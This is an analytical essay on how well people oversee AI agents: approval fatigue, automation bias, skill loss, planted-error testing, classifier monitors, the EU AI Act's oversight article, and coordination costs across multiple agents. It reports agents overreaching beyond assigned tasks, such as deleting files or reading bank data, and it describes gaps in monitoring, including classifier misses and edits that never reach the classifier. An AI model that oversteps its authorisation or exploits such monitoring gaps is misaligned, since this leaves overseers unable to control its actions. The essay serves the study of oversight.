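Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. They did coding work in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never actually ran.

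Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a second model, called a classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%. Having a person check those commands would therefore have added very little, unless reviewers were more careful when they had fewer requests to read. The programmer Simon Willison points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

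Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous commands appeared. If the late commands went mainly to people who clicked through requests quickly, part of the drop reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

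The testers may have been less careful than developers protecting their own code, since they had nothing to lose. But they knew they were being evaluated, and a clearly dangerous command should be easier to spot than a lease called "scan_0047". Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and published the result when it announced that auto mode would become the default for most subscribers.

### Approval rates and harm in ordinary use

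Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests to carry out a single action. That figure alone doesn't show that they are careless, because most of the requests are harmless. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% of the actions were bad.

By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can run almost any code, so they allowed nearly as much as approving everything would. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

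Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. They evidently read plans more critically than single requests. But a user can reject a good plan because she prefers a different approach, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how many faulty plans people catch.

Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

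This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. People who approve actions by hand may do so because they are working on riskier systems. The sample also included only sessions that the safety systems had flagged, so the percentages don't describe ordinary sessions.

### Independent studies

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people who do not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging an airport trip. Seven of the actions went beyond the tasks the participants had assigned. One would have read their bank transactions to help with a travel budget, and another would have permanently deleted an old work timesheet.

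The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach and allowed 94.1% of the actions the tasks required. The overreach included a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome and 88% of these participants allowed. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68% of the overreach. Twelve of the 34 approved deleting the timesheet.

These participants did far better than Anthropic's testers, but their job was easier. Each request described its consequence in plain language, and the whole study took about 11 minutes. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants had more reason to expect a bad one than a manager who has approved 300 harmless deletions.

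People also miss errors when they can see more than an approval box. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use Microsoft's Magentic-UI prototype to run three tasks at once. Of the 31 attempts that finished without technical problems, 16 ended with a wrong result.

The hardest task, calculating how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, went wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. In a simpler task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held only two. The study is small, but it shows that a reviewer who reads the log carefully can still be misled if the log is wrong, which Anthropic's experiment could not show.

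Developers who review code carefully may not review an agent's actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. This matters because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

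Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This may be because people who use agents heavily both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, so it doesn't show that awareness makes people careless. But it suggests that warnings alone won't fix the problem. The answers are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general.

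### What these rates do to the deferral formula

In the earlier worked example, acting has an expected value of −2 and doing nothing is worth 0. Handing the decision to a human reviewer is worth 6g − 8b − c, where g is the reviewer's chance of approving a good action, b is the reviewer's chance of approving a bad one, and c is the cost of asking. The new studies provide some values to try.

| Reviewers | g | b | Value of deferring before c |
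|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, overall | 0.97 | 0.864 | −1.1 |
| Early in a session | 0.97 | 0.83 | −0.8 |
| After 50 or more requests | 0.97 | 0.95 | −1.8 |
| Yan's participants who approved each action | 0.94 | 0.40 | 2.4 |

If reviewers catch dangerous commands at the testers' overall rate, deferring to them is worse than doing nothing, even if asking takes no time or effort. The testers would have had to catch at least 27% of the dangerous commands, about twice as many as they did, for deferring to be as good as doing nothing. At the rate from Yan's study, deferring is clearly worthwhile.

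These values are only illustrative. The 0.97 is the approval rate for all requests in ordinary use, not for good actions in the experiment, and the overreach Yan studied was often less harmful than the bad action in the example. The example also assumes that 40% of proposed actions are bad, which would be a very poor rate for a real agent.

Whether weak review is worth keeping also depends on the alternative. Its value of −1.1 is worse than doing nothing but better than the −2 from letting the agent act alone. The figures therefore support replacing weak review with something better or with a safer default, but not removing it and letting the agent carry out everything it proposes.

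### Why people miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car crash into an object on the road. An approval box encourages this bias because the agent has already proposed an answer and the manager needs a reason only to refuse it.

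Reviewers can stop looking closely at what they are approving as requests accumulate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls this approval fatigue. After 300 harmless requests, a reviewer can reasonably expect the next one to be harmless too, and clicking becomes a habit.

Rare errors are hard to spot even when a reviewer isn't tired. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searched cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. When an agent improves until it makes very few mistakes, the remaining ones therefore become harder to catch.

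Some approval requests give the reviewer too little information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files, as with "Run cleanup.py". These are reports of failures, so they don't show how often review succeeds.

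A reviewer can also lose track of the work, which researchers call a loss of situation awareness. Suppose the manager answers email for 20 minutes and misses the step in which the agent moves the scanned documents to a temporary folder. When she returns, a request to delete that folder will look routine to her. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, which Mitchell and colleagues cite as finding that developers become mentally distant from the code they have to review.

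### Bainbridge's irony

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, described a longer-term problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts that they could not work out how to automate. The operator then has to watch a system that usually works and take over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which operators used to maintain by doing the job every day. Automation removes this practice and handles the easy cases, so when operators do have to act, the situation is likely to be unusual. Bainbridge noted that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they gained by running it manually, which their successors may never learn. The most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least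 practice.

For example, a manager who used to file the documents in the shared folder herself knows which suppliers send leases as unnamed scans. She may forget this after two years of leaving the filing to an agent, and a replacement who has only ever approved the agent's work never learned it.

### Evidence that skills fade

The most direct recent evidence is the 2025 colonoscopy study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. They compared examinations done without AI assistance at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The difference was 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

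The study compared only unassisted examinations, so it measures what doctors could do without the tool. But nobody assigned patients or doctors to the two periods at random. The patients may have differed, the centres may have become busier, or doctors may have used the tool for the patients they were most worried about. The study covered only about three months before and after the tool's introduction, which seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose skill. They may instead have paid less attention because they had come to expect the tool's highlights.

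A 2014 study of airline pilots suggests that some skills fade more than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation turned off. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. This finding is relevant to overseeing software agents because that work is almost entirely mental.

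Neither study involved people who supervise software agents. They make it plausible that such people will lose skill, but they can't show how fast.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues combine these findings to argue a stronger claim, that overseeing an agent wears down the attention, judgement and expertise that oversight requires. They conclude that developers and employers should treat overseers' needs as being as important as the agent's capability. Their position paper reviews earlier research and presents no new data.

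The claim covers both a short-term loss of attention and a lasting loss of skill. Anthropic's experiment supports the first, which occurs within a session and might be reversed by a break. The evidence for the second is less direct, because the doctors in the colonoscopy study used a tool while doing the job themselves rather than overseeing a system that did it for them. Skills may fade from lack of practice rather than from oversight itself. If so, a reviewer who also does some of the work by hand could keep her skills.

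The paper answers three objections:

- People will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that she has to authorise as they happen. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Their evidence of decline here is thin, including a blog post, an anonymous Reddit post, a doctor's newsletter and a preprint on brain activity in people writing essays with a language model. Lower brain activity during a task may show only that the task took less effort. Anthropic's earlier usage data also suggest some adaptation, since experienced users approve less by hand and interrupt more.
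- Better tools and more transparency will solve the problem. They partly agree but reply that explanations can themselves mislead and can't give a tired person a rest. This answer holds up well. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on 12 people. They found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.
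- Better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has shown this yet and that training relies on people's approvals, which tired reviewers give too easily. That is a good reason not to abandon oversight now, but it cannot settle what future systems will need.

The paper gives less attention to whether software could do most of the reviewing. It recommends automated checks as a supplement to human review and mentions "guardian agents" that would watch for signs of fatigue. If, as in Anthropic's experiment, a classifier catches most obvious dangers and a person catches few, supporters of human review have to say which errors the person is needed to catch. The best answer is probably errors that only somebody with local knowledge would recognise, like the one in the lease example.

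### Helping people review better

Some evidence supports reviewing plans instead of single actions. It reduces the number of requests, and Claude Code's users push back on plans far more often than on single actions. How reviewers examine the plan also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI system produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

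The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental effort, but participants found the questions about changing a step more helpful. Doing both exercises may have been counterproductive. For the shared folder, a useful question would be "What is the agent assuming about the word 'old'?"

A manager who reviews the plan can still miss errors that arise during execution. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. People found fewer errors with a flowchart of that process than with either of the other two summaries tested. The manager therefore needs to see some results, such as the list of files the agent selected, as well as the plan.

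Asking people to judge before they see the machine's answer counters anchoring, the pull of a suggestion on their own judgement. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people think first in 2021. About 200 participants chose healthier substitutes for ingredients in a meal with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. The methods reduced overreliance compared with only showing explanations, but participants liked the most effective methods least.

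That experiment was about single decisions rather than long runs. The manager won't judge 412 files in advance, but she could judge 10 before seeing the agent's proposals. Any disagreement would reveal a problem with the agent's criteria or with hers.

Planted errors are deliberate mistakes that test whether a reviewer is paying attention. Airports, for example, insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes planting test actions among those an agent submits for review, with software that blocks a test action if the reviewer approves it.

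Planting errors is the best way to measure review, since a high approval rate could mean either a good agent or a careless reviewer. Ten planted errors would usually be enough to tell a reviewer who catches 90% from one who catches 14%, but not to reliably tell 80% from 60%. It is less certain that planted errors also improve review. They make errors more common, which should help if Wolfe's result carries over, but reviewers may learn to spot the tests and still miss real mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that employers could use the results to monitor staff.

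Unaided practice addresses skill loss rather than fatigue. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally so that they keep their skills. The remedy follows from Bainbridge's argument, but the evidence for it in agent oversight is indirect. Casner's results suggest that the practice should include the mental part of the job. The manager would learn more from deciding, without the agent's help, which files the office still needs than from dragging them into folders.

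Sending reviewers fewer requests may also help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a tiring reviewer to argue that sending her more decisions can make the system less safe. To illustrate with Anthropic's figures, suppose a filter sends a reviewer so few requests that late in a session she still catches 17% of the bad actions she sees, instead of 5%. Even if the filter passed on only a third of the bad actions, she would catch almost 6% of the total, which is more than the 5% she would catch without it. That is still very low, so reducing requests is not enough by itself.

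### Automatic review within limits that people set

In Anthropic's experiment, software caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did. It does worse when the danger depends on what the user meant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff, but missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

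In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise overwriting its history. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, partly because some file edits never reach the classifier.

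The classifier's input also includes only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward approval, and it leaves out tool results because they may contain instructions from an attacker. The input would therefore not show that "scan_0047" is a lease, even if the agent had opened the file. The classifier might still block the deletion, because it doesn't count vague requests such as "clean up my branches" as sufficient permission to delete things in bulk.

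People can tell the classifier which systems to trust, which actions to block and which exceptions to allow. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route. A person has to step in after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. People therefore use their judgement mainly before the run and in exceptional cases, while software does the routine monitoring.

However, people may not make firm decisions in advance. Yan had another group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. This group saw about 11 requests instead of 18, but it blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided on each request separately.

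The rules themselves did little harm. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision until the agent was working. They then approved 67% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% in the group without rules. Perhaps having set rules made them feel protected. The reason for the difference is uncertain, though, because the researcher added some participants to the rules group without random assignment, and people with "allow" or "never" rules saw fewer requests. The "never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions without anyone having to notice them.

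In Yan's third group, a model approved eight harmless or necessary actions and sent the other 10, including all the overreach, to the participants. They blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no more than people who saw all 18 actions. Filtering out safe requests didn't make people more careful, at least over such a short session. The model could not block anything itself, so the study didn't test automatic blocking.

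Anthropic still recommends that users review actions themselves when they make high-stakes changes to live systems. The detection rate of 13.6% doesn't necessarily count against this advice, because a developer who reads one important command with full attention is doing a different job from a tester clicking through dozens. The evidence favours reserving human review for such decisions and using firm limits and automatic checks for the rest. In the shared folder, the manager could forbid permanent deletion, let a classifier check routine moves, and look at a short list of scans that the agent could not identify.

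### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. Overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
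- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop the system safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, at least two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

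The law is unusual in naming automation bias, but the survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that making overseers aware of it may not change what they do. Article 14 also sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. A provider could supply a clear display, a warning about overreliance and a stop button, and reviewers might still miss most dangerous actions. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether such oversight counts as effective, and results from planted errors would be useful evidence. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that people may be unable to monitor and override agents that work too fast for them to follow.

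The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 would not normally cover an agent that tidies a shared folder, but it might cover one that decides which applicants' files to keep.

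## How coordination costs change as autonomy grows

To oversee an agent, the office manager spends time writing her request, answering questions, and finding out afterwards what happened to the files. Coordination costs include this effort and the agent's delays, such as the time it waits for her reply. If agents get harder to supervise as they become more autonomous, these costs should rise. But an agent that works alone for an hour interrupts her less than one that asks about every file.

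The answer depends partly on whether she measures attention per job, attention per hour of agent work or her total workload, because one can rise while another falls. One long review can take more time than any short one and still take less than 40 short ones combined. If each job needs less of her attention, she may start more jobs and end up busier than before.

### Five parts of the cost

| Part | What it includes | Usual effect of more autonomy |
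|---|---|---|
| Briefing | Stating the goal, the limits and the local facts | Rises, because the agent asks fewer questions later; falls again if she can reuse the instructions |
| Waiting | The agent's idle time before an answer, and hers before a result | Fewer waits, but each may last longer |
| Reconstructing | Finding out what the agent did and why | Rises with the number of steps she did not see |
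| Checking | Judging whether the actions and the result are acceptable | Fewer checks, each covering more work |
| Repair | Undoing errors and redoing the work that depended on them | Rarer if the agent is reliable, but larger when an error has had time to spread |

Repair shows why the parts need separate treatment. Suppose a job has ten steps and the agent makes a mistake at the third. If the manager approves each step and notices the mistake, the agent redoes one step, but if she checks only at the end, she may have to discard eight steps.

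Partial success also creates work for the user. Passi and Singh point out that when an agent completes 80% of a task, the user has to work out whether the remaining 20% is ordinary tidying or a sign that the agent misunderstood the job. This requires both reconstruction and checking, and she has to do it before she can start any repair.

Briefing differs because the instructions can be reused. Forty minutes spent writing them is a lot for one folder, but comes to two minutes a run if the agent uses them 20 times. This works only while the runs stay similar. If the next folder belongs to the legal department, she has to reconsider the instructions.

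### How many agents one person can direct

Robotics researchers have a simple way to combine some of these costs. They call the number of robots that one person can operate at once the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, meaning how long a person can leave it alone before its performance drops too far. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, relate the number of robots to how long each stays active and how much interaction it needs. A common form of the equation, applied to software agents, is

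fan-out = (unattended working time ÷ attention time per agent) + 1.

Suppose an agent works for 12 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of the manager's attention. While it works, she can attend to 12 ÷ 4 = 3 other agents, so she can direct four in total.

Now suppose a more autonomous agent works for an hour, but its supervisor then needs 30 minutes to understand and check what it did. Her fan-out falls to 60 ÷ 30 + 1 = 3 because each stop takes seven and a half times as much of her attention, while the agent works alone for only five times as long.

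| Unattended time | Attention per stop | Fan-out | Attention per hour of unattended work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 4 minutes | 4 | 20 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 3 | 30 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 15 minutes | 5 | 15 minutes |

Only the attention time changes in the last row, but this reverses the conclusion. On this measure, coordination costs rise with autonomy if attention per stop grows faster than unattended time and fall if it grows more slowly, but the formula does not determine which will happen.

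The formula also optimistically assumes that the agents are alike and independent, that they never need attention at the same moment, and that switching between them takes no time. It assumes, too, that the manager does nothing else and never tires. Four agents is therefore the most she could oversee, and a poor target because they would fill her whole day even under these conditions.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, observed that more autonomy can give an operator free time, and that designers increasingly wanted operators to spend it managing more robots. Whether the time is free depends on how the operator feels about leaving a robot alone. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, therefore split neglect time in two: how long a robot can manage by itself, and how long the person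 thinks it can. They argue that the robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage, but that the number a person achieves depends on both. In their study, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out.

For example, an agent may work on the folder unattended for an hour, but a manager who has just lost a lease might check on it every five minutes. If each check takes four minutes, she can direct about two agents, although the formula gives 16. The opposite misjudgement is more dangerous. If she leaves an agent for an hour when it works well for only 12 minutes, her fan-out is high, but 48 minutes of the agent's work is doubtful.

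### Waiting for the reviewer

Agents don't coordinate their requests, so several may need the manager at once. All but one then have to wait, and the wait grows much faster than her workload.

In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait before a review starts is

average wait = average review time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share),

where the busy share is the fraction of time the reviewer spends reviewing. With 4-minute reviews, a reviewer who is busy 80% of the time makes each request wait 4 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 16 minutes on average. At 90%, the wait is 4 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 36 minutes. The difference between these two workloads is only 1.5 requests an hour, 13.5 instead of 12.

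The model assumes one reviewer who takes requests in order of arrival. Requests arrive at random, at the same average rate however long the queue is. Many reviews are short and a few are long. If every review took exactly four minutes, the average waits would halve, to 8 and 18 minutes.

The assumption about steady arrivals suits a large organisation with many agents. It exaggerates the problem for a manager with four, because an agent that is already waiting sends no new requests. With this taken into account, four agents that work for an average of 12 minutes and then need an average of 4 minutes of her attention, with both times varying at random, each wait about 4 minutes before she gets to them. About 2.4 of them are working at any moment, compared with 3 if none ever had to wait for another. Three agents with 60-minute runs and 30-minute reviews wait about 24 minutes each time. Longer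 reviews take more of the manager's attention and also make the other agents wait longer.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added waiting time to the fan-out calculation, which predicts how many uncrewed aircraft one operator can control. In a simulation with identical, independent aircraft, this cut the prediction by up to 67%, so a prediction of 12 aircraft could fall to 4.

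*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's* (Corbin, Kunzi and Yue, 2009), a set of course slides, lists three times when an aircraft waits for its operator: while she solves its problem, while she deals with other aircraft, and while she has yet to respond to a new situation. Cummings and Mitchell found that the main source of delay was the operator's loss of situation awareness.

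They also tested management by exception, in which the automation proceeds unless the operator objects. This puts her on the loop rather than in the loop, and should remove most of the queue. Predicted capacity was still 36% lower than the prediction that ignored waiting time, because she took time to notice what needed her attention. These results come from simulated flight, where a delay has different consequences from a delay in filing, but the same mechanism applies to a manager who is answering email when her agent stops at a locked file.

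An agent can reduce waiting by deciding for itself when a person hasn't responded within a time limit, as the meeting agents in Electric Elves did. But this may lead to more mistakes that need fixing.

### Reading 7,230 words about one question

The fan-out example assumed that a long run takes 30 minutes to review. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) examines Magentic-One's run on the presidents' birthplaces, which provides a rough check on that assumption. The run's log contained 90 messages and 7,230 words, so it takes about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute, a typical speed for silent reading.

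The agents also got the answer wrong. The correct cities were Braintree and Honolulu. In a second run, they used 71 messages and 6,368 words to answer a question about baseball statistics, and got that wrong too.

Six people with experience of language models had 15 minutes to find the errors in each of the two runs. On average, they read for about 10 minutes before trying to change anything. Eight others then received a list of the errors the first group had found and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer in one of the runs, and two of the eight succeeded.

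Repair was difficult even after participants had diagnosed the fault, although they had a tool, AGDebugger, that let them return the agents to an earlier point, edit a message and continue from there. Developers told the researchers that without such a tool, they had to restart the whole job to test a change, wait for it to reach the faulty step, and hope that the same error recurred. Participants rated resetting the most highly of the tool's features. It can shorten the repair of an analysis considerably, but it cannot restore a file that agents have deleted from someone else's drive.

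These numbers come from hard cases, because Epperson and colleagues chose questions that the system consistently failed. The participants were also debugging rather than doing their normal work, and newer models may need fewer messages. Someone who only wanted to check the answer could have found the cities with a list of presidents' birthplaces and a map, without reading the log.

Checking a result can therefore take much less work than reconstructing how the agent reached it, but only when an independent check exists and the method doesn't matter. In the fly laboratory, the agent's output passed its numerical check even though the agent had used one fly to represent the group. If the scientists had skipped the reconstruction, they would have been left with an invalid analysis.

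### A company that doubled its output

Software development shows how coordination costs can shift when people produce much more work with AI. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests each engineer completed per month. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product.

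The company reached its goal after ten months. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Only part of that increase came from AI. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and estimated that using AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

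| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. By a rough calculation from these figures, the total number of pull requests with a written human comment grew by about two-thirds, and the number without one grew fourfold.

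This resembles the queue model, except that the company shortened the queue by sending less work through it. Among pull requests that received a commented review, the slowest tenth had taken about 63 hours or more from first commit to completion. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The figure for all pull requests improved sooner because so many bypassed this kind of review. After the mandate, pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. This elapsed time includes waiting as well as attention.

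It is unclear whether the company lost anything by checking less. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is some evidence that the missing reviews would have caught little. But He and colleagues warn that such measures miss many defects, and that code can become harder to maintain long before anybody reverses it. The company also did not assign AI use at random. It had many new code repositories and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so He and colleagues consider its gains closer to an upper limit than to an average.

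In the study, the total load on reviewers rose because changes became easier to write, so there were many more of them. Human attention per change probably fell, but the total matters more to an employer planning its staff. The study does not show that coordination costs rise with autonomy, because it does not compare agents at different levels of autonomy.

### When agents coordinate with one another

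Having agents supervise other agents relieves the manager of some work, but the agents then have to spend time briefing, waiting for and checking each other.

If every agent can talk to every other, the number of possible conversations grows quickly. *n* agents form *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs: 3 agents have 3 pairs, 7 have 21 and 10 have 45. With one agent coordinating the rest, 10 agents need only 9 links, but the work then depends on how well the coordinator passes on instructions. A coordinator can leave out a necessary step, as people do when they brief a colleague. On a baseball question, Magentic-One's coordinator told the web-browsing agent what to find without telling it to sort the table first, and the browsing agent misread the table.

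*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Yubin Kim and colleagues, compared single agents with several kinds of agent team across 180 combinations of model, arrangement and task. On a financial task that agents could divide into separate parts, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. When agents divide a sequential job, each one passes an incomplete understanding of it to the next.

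In 2025, Anthropic described this trade-off in its research system, in which a lead agent sends others to search in parallel. The system beat a single agent by 90% on the company's own test. It also used about 15 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process and providers charge for) as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. In early versions, the lead agent sometimes created 50 helpers for a simple question. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but it had little reason to exaggerate the overhead.

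Smaller teams look like a sensible default. In *When Agent Governance Helps*, Johnson and Naimi (2026) draw on earlier literature to propose that teams of three to seven agents outperform teams of ten or more, but they did not test this. Kim's results suggest that the structure of the task matters at least as much as the number of agents.

Their experiments are relevant to how agents are briefed. Agents worked on simulated healthcare cases, including requests for an insurer to approve a treatment before it starts. On 25 such requests, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 24% without extra guidance and 40% with a long general procedure. It succeeded in 68% on a single attempt when given a description of what a finished case required, written for each case from the case's own policy and published standards. In care management, the general procedure worked better than the case-specific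 description. The general procedure did not reliably help weaker models.

All these differences are uncertain because each comparison had 25 cases or fewer. They do suggest that a longer briefing isn't always better, and that the most useful instructions may be those that have to be written afresh for each job. That would limit how much a manager can save by reusing instructions.

Coordination among agents can also make more work for human overseers. If the result is wrong, someone has to reconstruct what happened, including the messages the agents sent one another. A team of agents can therefore finish sooner than a single agent even though its work takes the manager longer to understand.

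### Coactive design

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues based a method called coactive design on these dependencies, and described it most fully in 2014. They objected to treating autonomy as the main thing to increase. In their view, a designer should first ask how people and machines will depend on one another in a particular job, and then decide what each must be able to do.

Some dependencies are unavoidable. The agent can't open a locked file unless somebody unlocks it. Others are optional but useful. The agent could sort the scans by itself, but the manager would recognise the landlord's letterhead faster. A scale of autonomy tends to hide the optional dependencies because it records who performs a task, not who could have helped.

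To manage dependence, each side needs three properties:

- Observable: the other side can see its relevant state, such as which files the agent has selected.
- Predictable: the other side can anticipate its actions well enough to rely on them, for instance that it always archives before deleting.
- Directable: the other side can influence what it does, for example by telling it to leave scans alone.

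Coordination places requirements on the person as well as the agent. If the agent can detect that the manager is at lunch, it can work on something else until she returns. If she always answers the same kind of question the same way, the agent can plan around her. Much of the work on oversight, including Passi and Singh's four conditions, concentrates on what the person needs from the agent.

Johnson and colleagues tested the idea with Blocks World for Teams, a simulated environment in which team members search rooms for coloured blocks and deliver them in a required order. Team members cannot see each other, and they see a room's blocks only when inside it. A person and a software agent could each do the whole job alone, but they waste effort if both go for the same block.

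*Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (2012) reports that giving an agent more autonomy eventually made the team perform worse. The researchers varied how much the agent decided for itself, from carrying out a person's commands to choosing and delivering blocks unaided, but did not add better support for coordination as it grew more independent. With more autonomy, the person had fewer commands to give but found it harder to tell what the agent was doing.

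This is the most direct experimental support for the claim that autonomy can raise coordination costs, but the agent's independence did harm only because nothing made up for the information the person lost. An agent that announced "fetching red from room 4" might have avoided much of the problem. The task was also a simple block-delivery game in which the partners constantly affected each other, whereas many office jobs have long stretches that nobody else depends on. The results support adding observability along with autonomy, and they give no reason to expect that coordination costs must rise when designers do so.

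### What people add to AI

Coordination is worth the effort if people and an AI system do better together than either does alone. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, each comparing people alone, an AI system alone and the two together.

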